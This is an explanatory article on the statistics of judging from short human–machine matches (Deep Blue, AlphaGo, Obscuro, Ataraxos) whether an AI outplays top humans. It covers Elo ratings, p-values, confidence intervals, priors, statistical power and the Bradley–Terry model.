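# Inferring when AI surpasses top human players from small head-to-head samples

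## What does it mean to say that a machine has overtaken the best human players?

A human–machine match is a series of games between a computer program and a strong human player, usually arranged to find out which plays better. Programs have played champions at backgammon, chess, Go and several video games, and when a champion loses, commentators tend to say that machines have overtaken humans at the game. That claim is about playing strength, which observers cannot see directly and must infer from a short list of wins, draws and losses.

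Matches against champions are short, mostly three to twenty games, because the games are expensive. The 1997 chess match between IBM's computer Deep Blue and the world champion Garry Kasparov lasted six games over nine days for a prize of $1.1 million, according to *25 Years Ago Today* (Yao, 2022). That is more than $180,000 a game, excluding hardware. Usually, one side is also better prepared. A programming team can study a champion's public games for months, while the champion may face a machine whose games nobody outside the team has seen. Kasparov himself complained of this, according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a survey of such contests.

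Informed people have interpreted the same six games in opposite ways. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Deep Blue* credits the machine with the first superhuman chess relative to the best human of its time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) denies that the win made Deep Blue the stronger player overall. Both sources accept the score, so they must disagree about what it supports.

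### Three claims behind one victory

Someone who hears that a machine has beaten the champion may take the news to establish any of these:

1. The machine won this match.
2. The machine's expected score against the best human is above ½ under stated conditions. (A player's expected score is the average number of points per game that the player would earn against a given opponent under given conditions, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.)
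3. The machine would beat any human, however well prepared.

The match result is a matter of record, but the expected score concerns games that nobody has played, and the two can favor different players. Suppose that against a certain champion a program wins 25% of its games, draws 40% and loses 35%. Its expected score is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, so the champion is the better player. If they play six independent games, the program wins the match about 28 times in 100, ties it 19 times and loses it 53 times. In those 28 cases, people would read of the defeat of a champion who was in fact stronger.

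A machine can also lose a match without being the weaker player. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM, lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point, as Canaan and colleagues recount. A few luckier dice rolls would have reversed the result without changing the program's strength.

The claim that a machine can beat any human, however prepared, is much stronger than the other two. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) builds something close to it into a definition of "superhuman": the machine must outperform the human in some games, and the human must never outperform the machine. Very few records could support that claim, and the record of OpenAI Five, a program for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, counts against it. The program beat the world champion team in April 2019, and OpenAI then let the public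 play it for four days. It won 99.4% of its competitive games, yet one human team beat it ten times in a row. If every team had faced the same 0.6% chance of winning, the probability of ten straight wins would have been about 6 in 10²³, which is too low for luck to explain the streak. That team's expected score must have been far above the average, most likely because its players had found a way of playing that the program handled badly. A program's average result against thousands of opponents is therefore very weak evidence of how it will do against an opponent who has found such a weakness.

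### The target claim

Anyone testing whether a machine has overtaken the best human players first has to write down the target claim, which is the exact statement the match is supposed to test. It should name the machine version, the human opponents, the rules and the preparation allowed. An adequate target claim might read: "Version 3.1 of this program, unchanged since 1 March, has an expected score above ½ against each of the ten highest-rated players in classical games, with equal numbers of games as White and Black, after each player has had fifty of its games to study for a month." Each phrase rules out an objection that one side or the other could otherwise raise after the match.

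The version matters because machines change faster than people do. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in 1997. In the 15 months between the matches, IBM's engineers doubled the number of positions it could examine per second, according to the University of Alberta's *Murray Campbell and Kasparov's blue day*. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professionals in private matches while it could see the whole map at once. After the developers made it move a camera around the map, roughly as a human must, one of the same professionals beat it in a live game. Combining results from different versions would not give the record of any one of them.

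Time control, the amount of thinking time each player gets, also matters. FIDE, the international chess federation, counts a game towards its standard ratings only if each player has enough time. Under the FIDE (2023) rating regulations, that means at least 120 minutes for a 60-move game if either player is rated 2400 or higher. A lead in five-minute games would not establish a lead in games this long. The claim may also need to specify the playing schedule. ChessBase's *How (not) to play chess against computers* advises grandmasters to keep such matches very short, on the grounds that even six games wear down the healthiest human. Researchers outside games often leave such conditions out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports of tests for AI systems that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 reported a human baseline, 47 of them with a numerical score, but only one stated a time limit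 for the humans.

Preparation covers what the human may study beforehand and what the machine's builders may alter between games. It can change a result substantially even when neither side's general playing strength changes.

"The best human" also needs defining. It might mean the reigning champion, the ten highest-rated players, or the player who does best against machines. That last player may not be a champion, since ratings come from games against other humans and some grandmasters are especially good at steering computers into positions they misjudge. Outside competitive games, the human comparison group can be broader still. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, which is a sensible baseline for judging whether a system is as capable as people generally are but doesn't help determine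 whether it has surpassed the best of them.

A claim that a machine has overtaken the best human players should also give a date, because humans improve, and a machine that could beat the best players of one decade may not beat their successors. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined 3.9 million classical chess games from before and after autumn 2020, when much better chess engines became freely available. Draws rose from about 24% of games to about 28%, as one would expect if everybody had become stronger, while the distribution of ratings barely changed. They estimate that a player rated 2000 after the change got results like those of a player rated 2144 before it. The gain was smaller for higher-rated players.

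### Expected scores and the Elo scale

Chess players express differences in strength on the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the formula for the higher-rated player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so E = 1/1.56 = 0.64. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. The formula can be rearranged to turn a score into a rating gap: D = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)). A machine that wins a match 4–2 has scored 0.67 per game, so the best single estimate of its lead is 400 × log₁₀(2), or 120 points. FIDE's printed tables, which use a slightly different curve, give about 125. For a perfect score, the gap is indeterminate and the tables list a notional 800, so a 3–0 win alone can't show whether a machine is 300 points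 ahead or 1,000.

Only differences in rating affect predictions on this scale. A player rated 2400 has the same expected score against a 2200 as an 1800 has against a 1600, and adding 500 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any prediction. Ratings from separate groups of players therefore aren't comparable unless the groups have played each other. The statistician Sonas (2003) faced this problem in *Man vs Machine* when he tried to name a favourite for a Kasparov match against a computer. The ratings of chess programs came from a Swedish association that played programs against programs, so a 2800 on its list was not equivalent to a 2800 on FIDE's.

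The formula also doesn't give the probability of a draw. An expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw, so a machine that wins 10% of its games and draws the rest has the same expected score, 0.55, as one that wins 55% and loses 45%. Both have a lead of about 35 points. Over six games, the machine that mostly draws wins the match 47% of the time and otherwise ties it, while the machine that never draws loses the match 26% of the time. These results differ because the two machines have different shares of decisive games, meaning games that one side wins.

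Draws become more common as players get stronger. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* found that equally rated players in a database of tournament games drew between 35% and 55% of the time, with more draws at higher ratings. Glickman's *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) puts the draw rate at about 95% for the top players in correspondence chess, where players may consult engines. Berg also found that moving first is worth about 35 rating points. Between equal players, that gives White an expected score of about 0.55, so a match with an odd number of games favours whoever has White in the extra one.

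### Four ways to weigh a result

Suppose the program in the invented example has won its match 4–2, with three wins, two draws and a loss. Statisticians have several ways to evaluate such a result, and they use them to answer different questions.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some test hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that the two sides are equal, with each winning 30% of games and the other 40% drawn. The probability that the machine scores 4, 4½, 5, 5½ or 6 points is then 0.123 + 0.064 + 0.024 + 0.006 + 0.001, or about 0.22. A machine equal to its opponent would therefore do at least this well in more than one match out of five.

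This does not mean there is a 22% chance that the players are equal, because the calculation assumed they were. The mistake is very common among people with training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including clinicians, researchers and statisticians, and found it in every group. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) also cautions that a small p-value is evidence against the whole set of assumptions behind it and does not show which of them is wrong. For a match, these assumptions include independent games, an unchanged machine and an unchanged human. A p-value of 0.01 could have been explained by superior strength, but also by a tired champion or an unequal chance to prepare.

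A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of values that a test at the 5% level would not reject. For the 4–2 match, the usual approximation is the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.67 ± 1.96 × 0.15, which gives a range from 0.37 to 0.96. On the Elo scale, that is from 94 points behind to 576 ahead. This approximation is crude with only six games, but a better one would not make the match conclusive. In an example from Bendtsen (2018), *Gentle Introduction to the Comparison Between Null Hypothesis Testing and Bayesian Analysis*, a coin lands heads 540 times in 1,000 flips, and the standard error is 0.016, about a tenth as large as the match's. If the method's assumptions hold, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way contain the true value, but this does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

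The likelihood of a given strength is the probability of the observed result if the program had that strength. Three wins, two draws and a loss can occur in 60 orders. If the program is the weaker player described earlier, the likelihood is 60 × 0.25³ × 0.40² × 0.35 = 0.053. If it is a stronger one, with 45% wins, 40% draws and 15% losses (an expected score of 0.65), the likelihood is 60 × 0.45³ × 0.40² × 0.15 = 0.131. The result is 2.5 times as likely for the stronger program as for the weaker one, which is only weak evidence that the program is the stronger one.

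Getting from there to the probability that the machine is better requires a prior, the probabilities an observer gave to the possible strengths before seeing any games. The posterior is those probabilities updated on the games. Someone who thought the two versions of the program equally likely should move to 0.131/(0.131 + 0.053), or 71%, for the stronger one. A sceptic who had given it 20% should move to (0.2 × 0.131)/(0.2 × 0.131 + 0.8 × 0.053), or 38%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same six games, but they still disagree about which side is better, and only more games or an argument about the prior will bring them to agree.

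### What a wrong verdict costs

If observers declare too early that a machine has overtaken the best human players, people start to rely on a machine that isn't yet better than the experts it replaces. Employers may let those experts go, and researchers may stop testing when more tests would have exposed the machine's weaknesses. Observers can easily make this mistake when a machine has a narrow strength. Canaan and colleagues cite a warning by the AI researcher Mike Cook that a Dota 2 program's skill in large team fights could make it seem better at the whole game than it was.

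Recognizing too late that machines have overtaken people can also do harm. In October 2003 Sonas, working from careful data, doubted that computers would inevitably surpass the top human chess players; AI Impacts estimates that they did so in 2006. The delay did little harm in chess, but it could do much more with a dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with making a pathogen, because safeguards timed to the moment of overtaking would arrive after it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, therefore asks developers who compare a model with humans to publish the humans' results with a measure of uncertainty and to report any differences in test conditions.

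The usual statistical rule, which declares a difference only when the p-value is 0.05 or less, limits how often an observer will call a crossing that hasn't happened, but not how often they will miss one that has. In a six-game match under the assumptions above, the machine would need to win by at least 5–1 to meet the rule. A machine with an expected score of 0.65, about 108 Elo points ahead of the champion, would do that in only 17% of matches, so an evaluator who waits for such a result will usually recognize the crossing late.

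## How much can one short match show?

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws. This record is small enough to work through by hand.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Deep Blue scored 3.5 points in six games, an average of 0.583. On the Elo scale that is 400 × log₁₀(0.583/0.417), a lead of 58 points.

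The uncertainty in that estimate depends on how much single games vary. The six results were 1, 1, 0, ½, ½ and ½. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, or 0.458 − 0.340 = 0.118, so the standard deviation is 0.344. Dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 0.140 for the average score. The 95% interval is then 0.583 ± 1.96 × 0.140, which runs from 0.31 to 0.86, or from 140 Elo points behind Kasparov to about 310 ahead. This interval is too narrow, because the factor 1.96 is right only if the spread of single games is already known, and six games give a poor estimate of it. Student's t-distribution, the usual correction for small samples, widens the range to between 250 points behind and 660 ahead.

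A test of whether the two sides were equal is no more conclusive. The simplest, the sign test, ignores draws and treats each decisive game as a fair coin flip. Two or more heads in three flips come up half the time, so the one-sided p-value is 0.5. If we instead count the draws and assume that equal players would draw half their games and each win a quarter, the machine would score 3½ points or more in 39% of matches.

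The likelihoods are also close together. A machine whose true rates matched the record exactly (a third wins, half draws, a sixth losses) would produce two wins, three draws and a loss with probability 0.139. For a machine exactly as strong as Kasparov, the probability is 0.117. The record is therefore only 1.2 times as probable under the best-fitting hypothesis as under equal strength. For a machine 58 points weaker than Kasparov, the probability is 0.069.

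A common neutral starting point for estimating the probability that Deep Blue was the better player is the uniform prior, which treats every long-run share of decisive games the machine might win, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Under this prior, after w wins and l losses, the probability that the machine is the stronger side equals the chance of at most w heads in w + l + 1 flips of a fair coin. Deep Blue won two games and lost one, so its probability is the chance of at most two heads in four flips, which is 11/16, or about 0.69. That is 19 percentage points above the 0.50 this prior gives before the match. Someone who began with a firmer belief that the two were close, as if they had already seen four wins for each side, would end at 0.61.

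Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed he could have drawn. With that draw, the match would have ended 3–3 and the estimated lead would have been zero. The score is therefore very weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. Deep Blue was still the first machine to beat a reigning world champion in a match under tournament rules, although the two sides' preparation was far from equal.

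### AlphaGo's three matches

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won by larger margins. It beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. The player who moves second receives compensation that includes half a point, so these games could not end in draws and the sign test uses all of them.

For the 5–0 win, the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. For the 4–1 win, it is 6/32, or 0.19, because five fair coins show four or more heads almost one time in five. For the 3–0 win, it is 1/8, or 0.125.

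A 3–0 sweep has a p-value of 0.125, the smallest that three games can produce, so no three-game match can meet the usual 5% rule, however one-sided the play. That takes five straight wins. A somewhat weaker machine, with an expected score of 0.45, would sweep three games in 9% of matches. A machine 100 Elo points ahead would do so in only 26%, so a sweep is about three times as likely from the stronger machine.

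The standard error overstates the evidence from a sweep. Three identical results have no spread, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of no width. The exact binomial method avoids this by ruling out only the expected scores that would make a 3–0 result too improbable. At the 95% level, those are scores below 0.29, so the result does not rule out that AlphaGo was 150 Elo points weaker than Ke Jie.

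AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui is the strongest statistical result of the three matches, but Fan was the weakest opponent. He was a professional but not among the world's best, so the score is evidence about a different claim from the other two. Together the three matches give 12–1, with a p-value of about 0.002 under the hypothesis that AlphaGo was equal to its opponent in every match. DeepMind strengthened the program between matches, so rejecting this hypothesis shows only that at least one version of AlphaGo was better than the opponent it faced.

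Even so, observers in 2017 had good reason to think AlphaGo was ahead of Ke Jie, because they did not start from a uniform prior. Someone who carried over the 4–1 result against Lee Sedol would have put the probability that AlphaGo was stronger at 0.89 before the first game and at 0.98 after the third. This assumes that the newer program was no worse than the old one, which was safe, and that Ke Jie was no harder to beat than Lee, which was debatable.

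### How many games would be enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. A common target is 80%. For a match without draws and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of games required is roughly

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(E(1 − E))) / (E − 0.5))²,

where E is the machine's expected score. The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% target. For E = 0.75 the formula gives 22.5, so 23 games. Because the lead is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of games.

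The formula is slightly inaccurate for small numbers, so the table uses exact binomial probabilities, rounded in the first three rows. Its last column gives the chance that a 20-game match would produce a significant result, which takes at least 15 wins.

| Expected score | Lead in Elo points | Games for 80% power | Power of a 20-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 35 | 620 | 6% |
| 0.60 | 70 | 160 | 13% |
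| 0.65 | 108 | 70 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 147 | 37 | 42% |
| 0.75 | 191 | 23 | 62% |
| 0.80 | 241 | 18 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 382 | 8 | 99% |

A match of three to twenty games can therefore detect a very large lead but not a moderate one. When a machine is just overtaking the best humans, its lead is small, so a short match around that time will most likely be inconclusive.

For a fixed expected score, draws make results less noisy, because the variance of one game is E(1 − E) − d/4, where E is the expected score and d is the share of games drawn. A machine with an expected score of 0.60 and no draws needs about 160 games. If half its games are draws, it must win 35% and lose 15% to score 0.60, so it wins 70% of the decisive games. The table gives 37 games for a share of 0.70, and it takes about 74 games to get 37 decisive ones.

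But a machine's expected score moves towards ½ as draws become more common. For chess at the top, it is more realistic to assume that the machine wins a fixed share of the decisive games, say 60%. If half the games end in draws, its expected score falls to 0.55 and it needs 320 games to collect 160 decisive ones. At the 95% draw rate that Glickman gives for the best correspondence players, it would need 3,200 games to confirm a lead of about 3.5 Elo points.

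Deep Blue drew half of its games and won two-thirds of the rest. If those were its true rates, a match would have needed about 110 games to have 80% power. At the 1997 pace of six games in nine days, it would have lasted more than five months, and at that year's prize per game it would have cost about $20 million.

How an evaluator scores draws also matters, because a measure that counts only wins treats a draw the same as a loss. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, had the chess engine Stockfish play itself at three strength settings, forcing one side to begin with a particular move. Between the weakest and the strongest setting, the share of games White won fell from 51.0% to 42.4% in one set of games, and the share Black won fell from 44.2% to 38.9% in another. Neither colour had gained at the other's expense;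 draws had risen from 1.1% to 16.2%.

The same experiment shows that luck can distort a ranking even after many games when the contestants are close. Flick and colleagues ran 290 games for each of ten openings at each setting, far more than any champion has played against a machine. They then simulated such studies, assuming that the openings' true win rates had a standard deviation of three percentage points. The opening that finished first was truly the best in only about 44% of the simulations. In the real games, the leading opening changed from one setting to the next, and two of the leads were by a single game.

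They also retested the worst performer among White's first moves, a quiet pawn move, and the new games did not confirm that it was weak. The most extreme of ten results is usually extreme partly by chance. Match planners face the same problem if they choose the length of a rematch from the lead in a famous first match. That lead is probably inflated, since matches tend to become famous when the score is lopsided, so the rematch will probably be too short.

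### Two matches of twenty games

Two recent research teams, working on different games, each had an AI play a top human specialist twenty times. Both games involve hidden information, which makes them hard for programs that rely on calculating ahead.

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game. In August 2024 Obscuro played the top-ranked player on the chess.com leaderboard, whose rating was 2318. Each side had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. They played ten games a day for two days, so the human had a night to analyse the first ten. Obscuro won 16 games and lost 4.

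Zhang and Sandholm report a two-sided p-value of 0.0118, which also counts results equally lopsided in the human's favour. The one-sided value, comparable with the others here, is 0.006. Obscuro's score of 0.80 and estimated lead of 241 Elo points are the same as AlphaGo's against Lee Sedol. The 95% interval for Obscuro's lead starts at 44 points ahead after twenty games, while AlphaGo's started at 161 points behind after five.

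Before the match, Obscuro had also scored 97–3 against players rated between 1450 and 2006. The researchers excluded another 17 games for reasons such as disconnections and opponents who left early or lost on purpose. These hundred games are much weaker evidence about who is best than the twenty-game match, because by the Elo formula the best human, rated 2318, should himself score about 97% against a player rated 1728, the middle of that range. The claim that Obscuro had passed him therefore rests on the twenty games. It is also limited to fast games, since players of this variant rarely play slow ones.

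Stratego is a board wargame in which each player commands 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that its developers rate as far above the best humans. In a series recorded in their game archive, Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings.

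Niemeijer had an advantage because he knew that Ataraxos would play a fixed strategy throughout, so he could look for a weakness in early games and exploit it in later ones. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the machine. Niemeijer evidently found no such weakness in twenty games, though one might have emerged in a longer series or against more players.

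The table compares the six matches. The p-values and posteriors use only decisive games, and the posteriors start from the uniform prior. The intervals are exact for the matches without draws and use the standard error for the other two.

| Match | Wins–losses (draws) | Lead in Elo points | 95% interval | One-sided p | Probability that the machine is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 2–1 (3) | 58 | −140 to 310 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
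| AlphaGo–Fan Hui | 5–0 | no upper limit | above −15 | 0.031 | 0.98 |
| AlphaGo–Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 241 | −161 to 918 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| AlphaGo–Ke Jie | 3–0 | no upper limit | above −154 | 0.125 | 0.94 |
| Obscuro–top-ranked human | 16–4 | 241 | 44 to 486 | 0.006 | 0.996 |
| Ataraxos–Niemeijer | 15–1 (4) | 301 | 171 to 616 | 0.0003 | 0.9999 |

Only the two twenty-game matches have intervals that lie wholly above zero. The 5–0 win passes the one-sided test but just misses here, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end. Twenty games were enough because the leads were very large. If Obscuro had been 70 points ahead, the same match would have had a 13% chance of detecting that lead.

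All these figures assume independent games, but games in one match are probably not quite independent. A player who sleeps badly or misjudges a type of position may do worse in several games. If the results of any two games have correlation r, then n games carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r as low as 0.05, twenty games count as about ten. Obscuro's 16–4 would then count as roughly 8–2, with a p-value of 0.055, and would no longer pass the 5% test. The Ataraxos result holds up better, since even 7–1 in decisive games gives a p-value of 0.035.

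Playing more games doesn't show that an AI surpasses top players if its opponents are weaker than those players. DeepNash, the DeepMind program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), won 42 of 50 ranked games on an online platform. A player evenly matched with its opponents would do that well less than once in a million tries. DeepNash still ranked only third on the platform, because most of its opponents were weaker than the top players.

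Samples can be much larger when games are quick and played online. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for the real-time strategy game that beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The first score implies a lead of 180 Elo points, with an interval from about 135 to 230. The second implies a lead of 100 points, but its two-sided interval runs from 6 points behind to about 210 ahead, so a 64% score over fifty games does not rule out equal strength.

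## What does the Bradley–Terry model add, and where does it fail?

The calculations so far used only games between the machine and its human opponent. Both have usually played other people too, including some opponents in common. The Bradley–Terry model puts all these results on one scale, so that games against third parties also count as evidence. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed it for chess tournaments in 1929, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

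### The formula and how to fit it

The model gives each player one fixed strength, a positive number π. The probability that player i beats player j is

P = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 2 in 60% of games. Only the ratio of strengths matters, so doubling every strength leaves the win probabilities unchanged.

This is the Elo formula in other symbols. If we define a rating as R = 400 × log₁₀(π), the probability becomes the expected-score formula given earlier, with D = R_i − R_j. A chess federation adjusts each rating a little as new results come in, whereas a full Bradley–Terry fit uses all the games at once. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) describe the federation's adjustments as a step-by-step way of estimating Bradley–Terry strengths.

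To fit the model, we choose the strengths that maximize the likelihood. The likelihood is the product, over all pairs of players i and j, of P for every game i won and 1 − P for every game j won. The strengths that maximize it are the maximum-likelihood estimate. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, point out that at this maximum each player's number of wins equals the number the model predicts for the games that player played. They also describe a method, due to Ford in 1957, that is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It gives every player a strength of 1, then repeatedly replaces each strength π_i with player i's number of wins divided by the sum of 1/(π_i + π_j) over that player's games, until the strengths settle.

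The Bradley–Terry model adds nothing when two players have met only each other. For AlphaGo's 4–1 win against Lee Sedol, it gives a strength ratio of 4, or 241 Elo points, the same result as the simple formula.

Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022) proved in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* that, with many players, the error in one player's estimated strength on a natural-log scale is close to the points scored minus the points expected, divided by the sum of P(1 − P) over the games, where P is the player's expected score in each game. The standard error is therefore the standard deviation of the player's total score divided by that sum. One unit on that scale is 174 Elo points.

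The quantity P(1 − P) is the slope of the expected-score curve. It is 0.25 when the players are equal and 0.08 when they are 400 points apart, so a game against a much weaker opponent gives about a third as much information as an even game.

### Draws and the first move

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for draws. The usual fix counts a draw as half a win and half a loss. Butler and Whelan say this can work well for estimating strengths, although it breaks the assumption that each game has only two outcomes. This fix also overstates the uncertainty, because scores vary less when some games are drawn than when every game ends in a win or a loss.

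Davidson proposed a proper extension in 1970. A win for i, a win for j and a draw have probabilities in the proportions

π_i : π_j : ν√(π_i π_j),

where ν measures how often draws happen. If we ignore the drawn games, the original formula still holds for the rest, and draws are most likely between equals, as one would expect.

Davidson's model fits Deep Blue's 1997 record exactly with a strength ratio of 2 and ν = 2.12. On the Elo scale, a ratio of 2 would be a lead of 120 points, but Deep Blue's score implied a lead of 58. Davidson's strengths describe only the decisive games, so they exaggerate the gap in points scored. When ν is 2, meaning equal players draw half their games, the Davidson gap is exactly twice the Elo gap that gives the same expected score. Published ratings are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

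A single ν may also be too simple for chess. Butler and Whelan cite a 1990 study by Joe, who found that some players draw more often than others after allowing for the strength of their opponents. Giving each player a separate ν accounts for this but requires estimating one more number per player.

The model represents the advantage of moving first with one more parameter, γ, which multiplies the strength of the player with White. Berg's figure of 35 rating points for this advantage corresponds to γ = 1.22.

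### Measuring a machine against a champion it has not played

In this model, odds multiply along a chain of opponents, so we can estimate a program's chance of beating a champion it has never played. If the program has 3 to 2 odds of beating a grandmaster, and the grandmaster has 1 to 3 odds of beating the champion, then the program has 1 to 2 odds of beating the champion, or a 33% chance.

Indirect evidence is less precise because the errors in the two links add up. If each link rests on n games, the indirect comparison is about as precise as n/2 direct games, so matching the precision of a direct comparison takes about four times as many games in total. But those games are much easier to get, and the grandmasters have usually already played hundreds of games against the champion and each other.

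For example, the Israeli chess program Deep Junior played one slow game against each of nine grandmasters at Dortmund in July 2000. The grandmasters' ratings averaged 2702. Deep Junior won two games, lost two and drew five. The last column shows the expected score of a player rated 2702 against each opponent.

| Opponent | Rating | Deep Junior's result | Expected score at 2702 |
|---|---|---|---|
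| Bareev | 2702 | ½ | 0.50 |
| Hübner | 2615 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Adams | 2755 | ½ | 0.42 |
| Khalifman | 2667 | ½ | 0.55 |
| Kramnik | 2770 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Akopian | 2660 | ½ | 0.56 |
| Anand | 2762 | ½ | 0.41 |
| Piket | 2649 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Leko | 2740 | 1 | 0.45 |

The expected scores add up to 4½, which is what Deep Junior scored, so 2702 is the maximum-likelihood estimate of its rating.

The standard error depends on the sum of P(1 − P) over the nine games, which is 2.20. Without draws, this sum would also be the variance of the total score, giving a standard error of √2.20/2.20 = 0.67, or 117 Elo points. Each draw reduces the variance by 0.25, so the five draws bring it down to 0.95. The standard error is then √0.95/2.20 = 0.44, or 77 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2550 to 2850.

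Kasparov, who did not play at Dortmund, was rated about 2850 at the time. The best estimate of Deep Junior's rating was nearly 150 points lower, which gives it an expected score of 0.30 against him, and only the very top of the interval reached his rating. Kramnik was the highest-rated player present, and his rating was well inside the interval. So Deep Junior was playing like a strong grandmaster but was probably not yet Kasparov's equal.

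This interval is 300 points wide, compared with 450 for Deep Blue's lead over Kasparov. If the model's assumptions hold, nine games against other grandmasters gave a more precise estimate of Deep Junior's strength relative to Kasparov than six games against Kasparov himself gave for Deep Blue in 1997.

The same nine games also help with the problem Sonas faced, that programs and humans were rated in separate pools. Once one program has played rated humans, its result sets the offset between the two lists, and games against that program place every other program on the human scale. The error of 150 points either way then carries over to all of those placements.

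Filling in missing comparisons is useful outside chess too. In *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ranked 14 recommendation algorithms on 89 datasets. For triples of algorithms, the Bradley–Terry ranking matched the order on a given dataset slightly more often than a ranking by average score did (51.0% versus 48.8%). They also found the Bradley–Terry ranking substantially more stable when some results were missing.

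### Undefeated players

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0. The likelihood of that record is P⁵, where P is AlphaGo's probability of winning a game. This likelihood keeps growing as the strength ratio grows, so the ratio has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Ford showed in 1957 that, in general, finite estimates exist for all players only if the players cannot be split into two groups where one group won every game between them.

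This condition always fails when a player is undefeated, but it can also fail when every player has lost a game. In an example adapted from Butler and Whelan, two programs split two games with each other, two grandmasters do the same, and a program wins the only game between a program and a grandmaster. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then that either program beats either grandmaster with probability 1, even though three of those four pairings were never played.

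Extra parameters make this worse. When Butler and Whelan added a home-advantage parameter to the model for the same five games, the fitted model predicted all five results with certainty. Fitting a first-move advantage to a short match can cause the same problem.

Their remedy is to trace who has beaten whom, directly or through a chain of other players, to find which probabilities the fit pushes to 0 or 1. They set those games aside and estimate the remaining probabilities. They then rank players by average winning probability against all the others, counting ½ where the data leave a pairing open. In the example, the programs get 0.83 and the grandmasters 0.17. The resulting order is sensible, but the method still treats a 5–0 winner as certain to win the sixth game.

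The alternative is to pull the estimates towards each other. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) does this by adding a small fraction of a win, ε, to both sides of every pair that has played. With ε = ½, a 5–0 result becomes 5½–½ and the estimated lead is 417 Elo points. The lead is 683 points with ε = 0.1 and 311 with ε = 1.

An earlier version of this method added ε to all pairs, including those who had never met. Yan shows that with this version, changing ε from 0.1 to 0.5 reversed the order of two players in a four-player example. Under Yan's rule, the order in that example stayed the same as ε increased from 0.001 to 2, but the gap between the top player and one who had lost a single game to that player shrank from about 1,200 Elo points to 70. An evaluator can therefore trust such a method much more for the order of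 the players than for the size of a lead.

### How much the prior decides

A penalty of this kind is equivalent to a prior. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that the most probable strengths under a prior are the same as a penalized maximum-likelihood estimate. Writing the penalty as a prior lets people see it and argue about it.

A flat prior, which treats every gap in rating as equally likely, does not solve the problem. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) shows that it gives a usable posterior only when Ford's condition holds, and in that case no prior is needed. Whelan argues that a good prior should treat all players alike, treat wins and losses symmetrically, have a finite total probability, and not change when someone adds a player who has played no games. A normal (bell-shaped) prior on each player's log-strength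 meets all four criteria.

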